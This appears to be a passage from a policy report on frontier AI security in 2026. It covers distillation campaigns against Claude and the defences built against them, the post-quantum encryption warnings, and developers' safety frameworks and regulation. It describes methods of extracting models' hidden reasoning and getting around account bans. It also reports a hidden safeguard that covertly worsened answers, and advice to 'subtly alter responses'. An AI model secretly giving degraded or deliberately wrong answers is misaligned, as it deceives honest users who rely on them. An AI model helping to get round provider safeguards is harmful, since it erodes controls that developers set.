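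The law also treats the two kinds of copying differently. Stealing trade secrets is a crime, and in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for taking AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Distillation is an ordinary and legitimate training method, but Anthropic accuses the companies that copy Claude of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. A developer can sue over a breach of its terms, but that is hard when the customer is overseas and signed up under a false name. Some of the methods used to get access to a model are crimes, though. Anthropic says the services supplying distillers open accounts with stolen credit cards and use stolen API keys.

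### The campaigns against American models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September threat report covers seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
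|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | None | No count; bought transcripts from resellers |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times its whole February figure. Part of the increase may come from better detection.

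Also in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

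Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the Chinese embassy rejected the advisory and the six companies did not reply. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique, but they object to companies hiding their identities to get around a ban on their access.

The basic accusation is credible because Anthropic traced accounts through network addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But Anthropic shares technical evidence with the authorities, so its reports and the advisory may not be independent of each other.

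Some of the advisory's dates also appear inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 a month later, and R1 had been out since January. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, or the dates may be wrong.

### How much of China's progress it explains

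The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. They also say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Just Security makes the more modest claim that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

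Developers use distilled data mostly in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good material can change a model a great deal, so the volume of data alone doesn't show how much it helped. Even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training V3. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

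American developers also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and rapid Chinese progress looks like evidence that the controls have failed. If the progress depends on copying American models, the controls look more effective, especially since Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too.

For now it seems safest to treat distillation as one important factor among several. It can help a company stay close behind the leaders, but it can't supply the chips, the engineers or the model to start from. According to Axios, Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as defences improve. As a rough test, if American developers block most distillation of their models and Chinese models keep pace anyway, distillation was probably not the main reason they kept up.

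### Finding a campaign among ordinary customers

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so distillers usually go through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. Banning a single account achieves little because the network opens another.

Account verification makes new accounts harder to get. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters had exploited most. It can now also require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

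A distiller's request often looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might send. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. To notice this, Anthropic has to compare accounts and keep some record of past requests, as its 30-day storage rule allows.

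At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged at most about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds, which a business running coding agents might also reach. Providers can recognise the accounts more easily by examining them together for shared payment methods or synchronised timing. The three US agencies also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for personal subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company.

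Anthropic tries to trace the accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them as a group, but this may only pause the copying. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation by October, some less than two hours after they began.

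Strong defences at one company can also push distillers towards another. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable 5's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model. Anthropic has seen no attempts against its invitation-only Mythos models. This suggests restricting access helps, although distillers had easier targets.

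### Giving a copier less to learn from

A modern model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning is especially valuable to anyone distilling the model. A student model trained only on corrected code has to infer how the teacher model found the fault, whereas the reasoning includes those steps.

Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original. It tested the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for a model to fix. 许 reports that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. How much protection this represents depends on what the student would have scored without distillation. Summaries removed about two-fifths of the gain if that score was 60%, and more than four-fifths if it was 70%.

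Summaries do not cover the short passages Claude writes between tool calls (requests to run a program or open a file) when it works as an agent. These passages can also reveal its reasoning. For example, Claude might explain that a test failed because of a date format and that it will check the import function next. Anthropic has a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrite passages of 50 to 500 tokens as shorter paraphrases. The user can still follow the work, but a distiller gets less of the original reasoning.

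To test summaries and paraphrases as defences, Anthropic trained base models, which haven't yet learned to act as assistants, on transcripts from its live service. It counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker gets roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the student model really improves at high-risk tasks in coding, hacking or biology. According to ai.rud.is, the defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. This may be because biology tests depend more on facts, which survive a paraphrase.

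Anthropic judged the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get round them. At the time, it was using them together only on Fable 5. A bug had weakened the paraphrasing on one part of the service for a few days after that model's launch. A few days can matter, because MiniMax once redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

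Academic researchers have tried the more aggressive approach of altering a model's reasoning so that it still reads well but is less useful for training other models. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), researchers had a teacher model write good reasoning first and then rewrite it in this way. Student models trained on the rewritten text did worse, including two that were already fairly capable. Asking the teacher to write such text in one step barely worked, and students came within 3% of the accuracy they reached with normal reasoning.

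Most studies of this kind assume that the copier trains on whatever arrives, but *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tested a suspicious one who runs the text through a paraphrasing program first. The defence changed the style of the reasoning, and student models still learned poorly from it after paraphrasing. This is encouraging, but the published result comes from school-level maths problems, and a company that has collected millions of exchanges has the resources to try many other ways of cleaning them.

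### The weakness in encrypted reasoning

A model often needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. Leading providers send that reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, an August 2026 paper, showed that customers could recover this hidden reasoning. In October, Townsend (2026) reported a further weakness at OpenAI in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*.

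Anthropic has published several remedies, which restrict where the encrypted reasoning works and who can use it:

| Remedy | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Customers can't change the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning | Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, for API accounts created after 31 August 2026 |
| Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones | Newer Claude models |
| Only the organisation that made the request can use the reasoning | Sonnet 5.5 |
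| A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1 |

Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, so distillers can pay even for failed attempts. The charge applies only if the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless request in 1,000.

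Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that the new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so this figure would leave out any campaign using a method it hasn't noticed. The data distillers still collect could also be useful to them. If a campaign the size of Alibaba's lost 99% of its exchanges, about 1.5 million would be left. An exchange is smaller than a full transcript, but that many could still contain far more data than the 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack.

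### What honest users lose

Replacing a model's full reasoning with a summary can make its mistakes harder to diagnose. If a programmer's agent deletes the wrong file, the full reasoning might show that the model misread a folder name, but a summary may leave that step out. The smaller model that paraphrases the reasoning can also introduce errors. Researchers who study how models reason lose access to the original text, which Anthropic can still read.

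Some academic defences would make the model's text worse. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that an early method, antidistillation sampling, could produce meaningless fragments or switch languages mid-reasoning, even when the final answer was correct. The paper's newer method produces cleaner text. Summaries are less informative than full reasoning, but readers can understand them.

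Secretly altering answers is harder to defend. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for a hidden safeguard that worsened Fable 5's answers to suspected distillation attempts, according to goargulaainews.web.app (2026). Researchers and competitors objected that it could corrupt honest tests and development work. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard was quicker to introduce and easier to target narrowly, but admitted it had made the wrong trade-off. It replaced the safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 also makes for questions about hacking and biology.

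Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. A distiller who doesn't notice the change may spend months training on bad data. But Stan reports the criticism that wrongly suspected customers would get altered answers too. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested one defence in which the model writes a convincing solution with a deliberately wrong result. An engineer could build on such an answer with no reason to doubt it. Anthropic's present approach of visibly switching to a weaker model is better than the agencies' advice. Although the switch warns the distiller, it also lets an honest customer complain or go elsewhere.

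The October measures have smaller drawbacks. Some developers had to update their software, and customers now pay for requests that are wrongly blocked. At an error rate of just under 0.1%, a company sending a million harmless requests a month could have nearly 1,000 blocked. Anthropic also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, which other providers have a financial reason to accept.

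Distillation has also exposed the data of people who never chose to use Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 requests from its customers to Claude in ten days, then presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Some requests contained working passwords and companies' internal code. Anthropic also says that Xiaomi made training data by replaying its users' conversations through Claude, and that these included the names and contact details of hundreds of people. Those users can't protect themselves by reading Anthropic's privacy terms, because they don't know that Anthropic has their data.

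## The December 2026 warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. A thief who wants encrypted data usually tries to steal the key, because calculating it would take far too long. If a mathematical discovery makes a key much easier to calculate, guarding the key is no longer enough to protect the data.

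### What the agencies and companies said

The joint statement came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government. After consulting the companies, they concluded that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". This doesn't rule out a slow, expensive attack on a few valuable targets, or a wider threat later. They didn't name the companies or the affected methods and systems.

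The same day, the NSA told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems (the government's classified and military networks) to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

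According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), operators should list the public-key methods they use, decide what to do about equipment they can't update, and move from older versions of TLS to TLS 1.3. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant methods.

That evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice in a two-sentence statement. They urged organisations to adopt the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency, and to speed up the move "as soon as possible". The text appears in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) and on OpenAI's site.

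The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and about methods in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the methods or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation isn't fully independent.

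### Symmetric and public-key methods

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. AES-256, which developers use for stored weights and conversations, is symmetric. It is fast enough for terabytes of data, but both sides need the key, and a phone contacting a chatbot for the first time shares no key with the server.

Public-key methods let a phone and a server agree on a shared key over an open line. Suppose they openly choose the numbers 3 and 17. The phone secretly picks 6, calculates 3^6 = 729, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The server secretly picks 7, calculates 3^7 = 2,187, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 11. The phone then raises 11 to the power 6, and the server raises 15 to the power 7. When they divide their results by 17, both get a remainder of 8, which becomes their key.

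An eavesdropper sees 3, 17, 15 and 11, but neither secret power. Anyone can find the powers by trial and error when the numbers are this small, but no published method lets an ordinary computer find them in a useful time when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Many services use elliptic curves, which apply the same idea to a different kind of arithmetic and need shorter numbers. RSA, another common method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Once the phone and server have a key, they switch to a faster symmetric method for the conversation.

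Public-key methods also produce digital signatures, such as the ones Anthropic's engineers put on code changes. Anyone can check a signature with the public key that matches the signer's private key.

A large enough quantum computer could find the secret powers and the prime factors, though nobody is known to have built one. It would help much less against AES-256, where the best general quantum search would still need about 2^128 steps. The official migration therefore concerns key agreement and signatures, which are the subjects of NIST's guide, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The agencies have not said which kind of method the new discoveries affect.

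AI developers use both kinds. The last column of this table is hypothetical and applies only if someone can break the particular public-key method in use.

| What the developer protects | Symmetric method | Public-key method | What a broken public-key method could allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Encrypts the file | May deliver the file's key to a server | Recovering the key from a recorded delivery |
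| User traffic | Encrypts prompts and answers | Agrees the key and identifies the server | Reading recorded conversations or posing as the server |
| Signed code | Not needed | Signs changes and finished programs | Forging an engineer's signature |
| Attestation (a chip's signed statement of which software it runs) | Not needed | Signs the statement | Passing off an altered server as genuine |

A thief who recovered the key to the weights would still need the encrypted file. The physical security keys that staff use to log in also rely on digital signatures, so someone who could forge signatures might pose as an employee. But an egress limit built into hardware doesn't depend on this mathematics, and the impostor would still have to get terabytes past it.

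### The replacements and Anthropic's attack on them

Post-quantum methods run on ordinary computers but rely on different mathematical problems. NIST began publishing standards for them in 2024. The two most important are ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy on paper, but in hundreds of dimensions the best known methods would take far too long.

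On 30 November, two days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on this mathematics that unreleased Claude models had found. Outside cryptographers noted that the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run.

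Whitehouse said the undisclosed discovery that the agencies referred to was separate from this result. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's published work and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. As Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, NIST did not explain the private disclosures.

Governments are therefore asking organisations to adopt methods that one leading AI company trusts slightly less than it did in October. The request is still reasonable because nobody can use the new attack in practice, while a large quantum computer would break the older public-key methods. But it would be unwise to assume that the new methods will stay secure for decades, especially if AI keeps finding attacks.

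One precaution is cryptographic agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines as being able to replace cryptographic methods while keeping systems secure and running. A developer that chooses its methods in one central setting might switch within days. If engineers have written that choice into hundreds of programs, just finding every copy could take months. A service can also combine an old and a new method of agreeing on keys, so that an attacker has to break both.

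### Traffic captured today

Post-quantum methods protect only the data sent using them. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the G7 countries' security agencies count this practice among their leading concerns about quantum computing.

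The spy records the numbers that a phone and server exchange when they connect, along with the encrypted conversation. Years later, a quantum computer or a better mathematical method recovers the secret powers from those numbers. The spy can then work out the symmetric key and read the conversation, even if AES itself has not been weakened.

Storing conversations for this purpose is cheap. Ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes, so a one-terabyte disk can hold about 33 million conversations of that length.

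In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that the problem mainly concerns information that must stay secret for a long time. A bank login is over in minutes, so someone who learns how to forge it in 2036 can't use it in 2026, although the bank would need a new method by 2036.

Many conversations with chatbots need decades of protection, including those that contain a company's legal advice or the identity of a journalist's source. If a user describes a psychiatric diagnosis in 2026 and wants to keep it private for 30 years, the encryption has to hold until 2056. A provider that switches to post-quantum methods in 2029 protects later conversations, but not the three years of traffic that a spy may already have recorded.

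Weights usually lose their value much faster, because public models have been less than a year behind the best closed ones. Suppose a spy recorded an encrypted frontier model as it moved between two data centres in 2026 and could decrypt it in 2034. By then, the spy could probably download a much better model for free. The recording would also take up terabytes, and a careful developer rarely sends a whole model over networks that outsiders can watch.

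This comparison depends on how soon the spy can decrypt the recording. If it takes six months instead of eight years, the stolen model may still be among the best in the world. The methods that the weights reveal may also stay useful longer than the model itself. Developers therefore can't ignore captured weights, but the case for protecting user traffic early is stronger.

### The case for calm

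Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, gave the most alarming public account, saying that Cloudflare had been briefed, calling the matter "a big deal", and telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is at risk. This may be a sensible assumption for planning, but the agencies have not confirmed it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance still accepts larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change.

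Other outsiders have named particular methods, relying on an unnamed source or on the list of methods that the NSA told operators to remove. The list is weak evidence because, as Matishak and Martin note, none of those methods was approved for national security systems anyway, and the guidance doesn't call any of them broken or weakened.

Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings. According to Soghoian, he sees the migration as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, took the language as a push for organisations that are moving too slowly, according to Kanchwala's *'Do Not Ignore This'*. Experts interviewed in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move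 quickly.

Prince and Joyce may both be right. Cryptographers often call a method broken once someone finds a much faster attack than its designers intended, even if nobody could carry the attack out. Suppose a discovery cuts the work of breaking a method from 2^128 steps to 2^100. Cryptographers would consider this a major discovery, because it makes the attack about 270 million times faster, but a computer doing a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years. A second speedup of the same size would reduce that to about 80 minutes, so it would be prudent to start replacing the method after the first.

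Soghoian warns that a rushed migration would cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems. An AI developer that makes a mistake while replacing its code-signing system could lock out its own engineers or introduce a security flaw that the old one did not have. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, wants organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommends a "measured approach" for most others.

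The secrecy makes planning harder, because a developer that has not been briefed can't tell whether to protect its user traffic or its code signing first. The companies that made the discoveries can tell, so they have a head start in protecting themselves. Still, publishing the discoveries could help attackers before defenders are ready, which is a good reason to wait.

### Deadlines and the companies' own plans

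In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the federal migration, but accounts of its deadlines differ. Otto writes that it moved the completion deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin report that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, but that the most important systems must switch their key agreement by 2030 and their signatures by 2031. Kanchwala also gives 2030 and 2031. Changing key agreement first makes sense, because spies can already record traffic to decrypt later, whereas a forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts it.

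These dates may still change. NIST published its transition guide in October, and on 3 December it said it would soon set a faster timeline for retiring the older standards, according to Soghoian.

The companies have said much less about their own systems. Their joint statement gives no date for any of the eight to finish its own migration, and does not mention model weights or users' conversations. Google is the most specific, having announced a 2029 target in March. Otto describes this as the deadline for Google's own systems, while Sabin describes it as one Google recommends.

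OpenAI and Anthropic could usefully publish separate migration dates for user traffic, the delivery of keys to weights, code signing and staff logins, since a single date would hide large differences between them. Software updates can change how an app connects to a chatbot, but attestation may depend on signing methods built into a chip, which the developer can't replace on its own. The NSA warns that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could create lasting weaknesses and require costly replacements. An AI developer ordering chips for a new data centre may therefore have to decide on this protection years before the deadline.

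## Company frameworks, laws and audits

Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves how much protection a model needs, including whether it warrants special chips or isolated rooms. Each publishes a policy, called a safety framework, that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and each largely judges its own compliance. California and the European Union now require such policies, and the White House has obtained promises of outside audits.

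### Four developers' commitments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. Meta starts from specific catastrophes, such as an AI that breaks into a well-defended company network without human help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines Meta's policy and those of eleven other companies, and the Meta row below is based on it.

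| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Attacker to resist, or standard to meet | If security falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated AI research | ASL-3 or better, which excludes states that target Anthropic and insiders with access to weights | Anthropic reports the gap, but promises to delay only in limited circumstances |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | No attacker named | No release at High; safeguards during development too at Critical |
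| Google | A "critical capability level" | RAND's SL2 with additions, SL3 or SL4 | Google may proceed if it judges its security adequate |
| Meta (2025) | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | At the top level, access for a few experts only | Meta stops development |

Google is the most specific about attackers because it uses RAND's security levels (SLs). For a model that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, it recommends SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as a dedicated insider-risk team. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 once a model can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.

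Google also considers how stricter security could hinder research. It accepts that states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but expects automated defences to limit the harm from a theft, so it recommends no more than the strengthened SL2. That is reasonable only if defenders have a similar model and enough time to use it. A state that stole the model could start attacking the same week, while a hospital might need months to fix its software.

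All four companies' frameworks let them take competitors into account. Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. Meta's strictest rule may no longer apply once a rival's model can cause the same catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 policies also have clauses that let the companies consider competitors' practices.

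Such clauses make sense when an equally capable model is free to download, but they work badly between companies that all keep their models secret. Suppose three developers each have a model that needs SL3 but protect it only at SL2. Each could cite the other two's security as a reason not to improve its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken collectively in this way.

OpenAI won't release a model it rates High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it doesn't define how secure the weights must be. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company hadn't yet said how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The model arrived before the protections were complete, as OpenAI was still defining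 and introducing some of the necessary security rules in August.

The companies also differ in who makes the final decision. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the strengthened SL2 but calls the governance section thin and finds little outside accountability.

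### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

In the first version of its policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do but won't promise to do alone.

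The two lists differ most for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights would not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security around RAND's SL4. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish what it finds. Because the plan mostly describes work rather than a required result, Anthropic could complete every project and still lose the weights to a state.

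Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its models had come close to some thresholds, but tests couldn't establish whether they had crossed them, so the case for asking others to act was weak. Governments had moved slowly. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement without government help, as RAND had suggested about SL5.

RAND's remark concerns SL5, while Anthropic's recommendation is closer to SL4, so the remark is weaker support than it appears. But Anthropic has since said that no frontier developer can stop the state attackers its current standard excludes, so SL4 may also be unachievable for now. Governments could help at either level, for example with classified warnings about spies and software flaws.

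Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful ones can no longer do research on the best models. This argument applies better to pausing than to protecting weights, because a developer with the world's best model reduces the risk of theft by protecting it, even if every rival is careless. The argument is more relevant to security when several companies have similar models, because a thief can choose the one with the weakest security.

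One criticism is that Anthropic withdrew a promise just as it was about to become difficult to keep. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, confirms that the old policy presented some of the present recommendations as commitments Anthropic would meet alone. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it narrowed its definition of covered insiders in the same month that it activated ASL-3.

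Anthropic's old promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate was less definite than it sounded, because the company had never defined the security it would require at the next level, ASL-4. It says it could have kept the promise by setting an easy standard for that level, but that this would have defeated the purpose. The revision is therefore a weaker commitment but a more honest account of what the company expects to achieve. The change still matters because an employee or journalist could once ask whether Anthropic had kept its promise to stop, and the company can now answer that it did not promise to stop alone.

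Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. The most likely situation is probably that several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which meets neither condition. Anthropic says it might pause then too, but doesn't promise to.

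The revision does add a check for cases where Anthropic relies heavily on the fact that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the risk report, so at least some people outside management would have to give their approval before such a decision.

### Grading twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, with tentative wording such as "we may consider" scoring lower than "we will".

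Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The median company scored 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not making commitments that a competitor has already made.

The study calls weight security "containment". It grades companies separately on whether they say what their security must achieve, whether they say which measures they will use, and whether they show that those measures are enough.

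| Question | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company say what its security must achieve? | G42 90%, Google DeepMind 75%, Meta 75% | OpenAI 10% |
| Does it describe the measures and support them with evidence? | Amazon 74%, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% | Meta 10%, xAI and Naver 0% |
| Does it show in advance that the measures are enough? | Amazon 50%; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 25% | The other eight, 10% or less |
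| Does an outsider verify this? | Anthropic and OpenAI 25% | No substantive process at the other ten |

Meta states a security goal but says little about how it will reach it, while OpenAI lists security measures without saying when they would be enough. An auditor needs both the goal and the measures, because a list of measures can't show that a model is secure unless someone has specified which attackers they should stop.

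Amazon's high score also shows that a detailed document can make a company's security look better than it is. Amazon described its security infrastructure in nearly three pages, naming AES-256 encryption and a certified key management service. These are sound choices, but thieves usually get around strong encryption by stealing a login. Amazon's use of formal methods, which prove mathematically that certain controls work as designed, is more impressive.

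The study has several limitations, most of which its authors acknowledge. They graded what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company could score well while breaking its promises, or score badly despite having excellent security. They mostly checked whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one. Scoring took judgement, though they published their reasons for all 780 scores. They also used a demanding benchmark that three of them had helped develop. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

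The ranking is less useful than the gaps the study found. Meta finished one point above Google DeepMind, but another assessment that looked beyond frameworks scored Google at 20% and Meta at 5%. The study graded Anthropic's policy before the February revision, so the policy's 34% score is weak evidence about the current version.

### Rules from Brussels, California and Washington

| Rule | What it asks for on security | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty |
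|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A framework with adequate protection against theft, supplied to the EU's AI Office | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and compliance with it | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
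| White House accord | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None |

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". Signing the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Under the Code, signatories should specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers, according to The Next Web. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

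OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for both the EU and California, is an example of what the rules produce. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires more than one person to approve access to them and keeps detailed logs. It also screens employees and contractors, and by default limits what models can send out of their isolated test environments. The document doesn't specify which attackers these measures are meant to stop. For EU purposes, however, it is only a public summary, so the AI Office may have more detail.

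SB 53, by contrast, lets the state seek a fine if a developer breaks its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A $1 million fine would also be small for a frontier developer, at just over 1% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. A finding that the company had misled the public about its security might cost it more in lost customers.

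A law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI writes that it "may" monitor and log grants of access to model parameters, a commitment that would be almost impossible to violate. A promise to log every grant and review the log weekly would be much more useful to an outsider, but would expose the company to a fine whenever someone missed a week. Minimum requirements would reduce this incentive, because a company couldn't escape them by writing a vaguer document.

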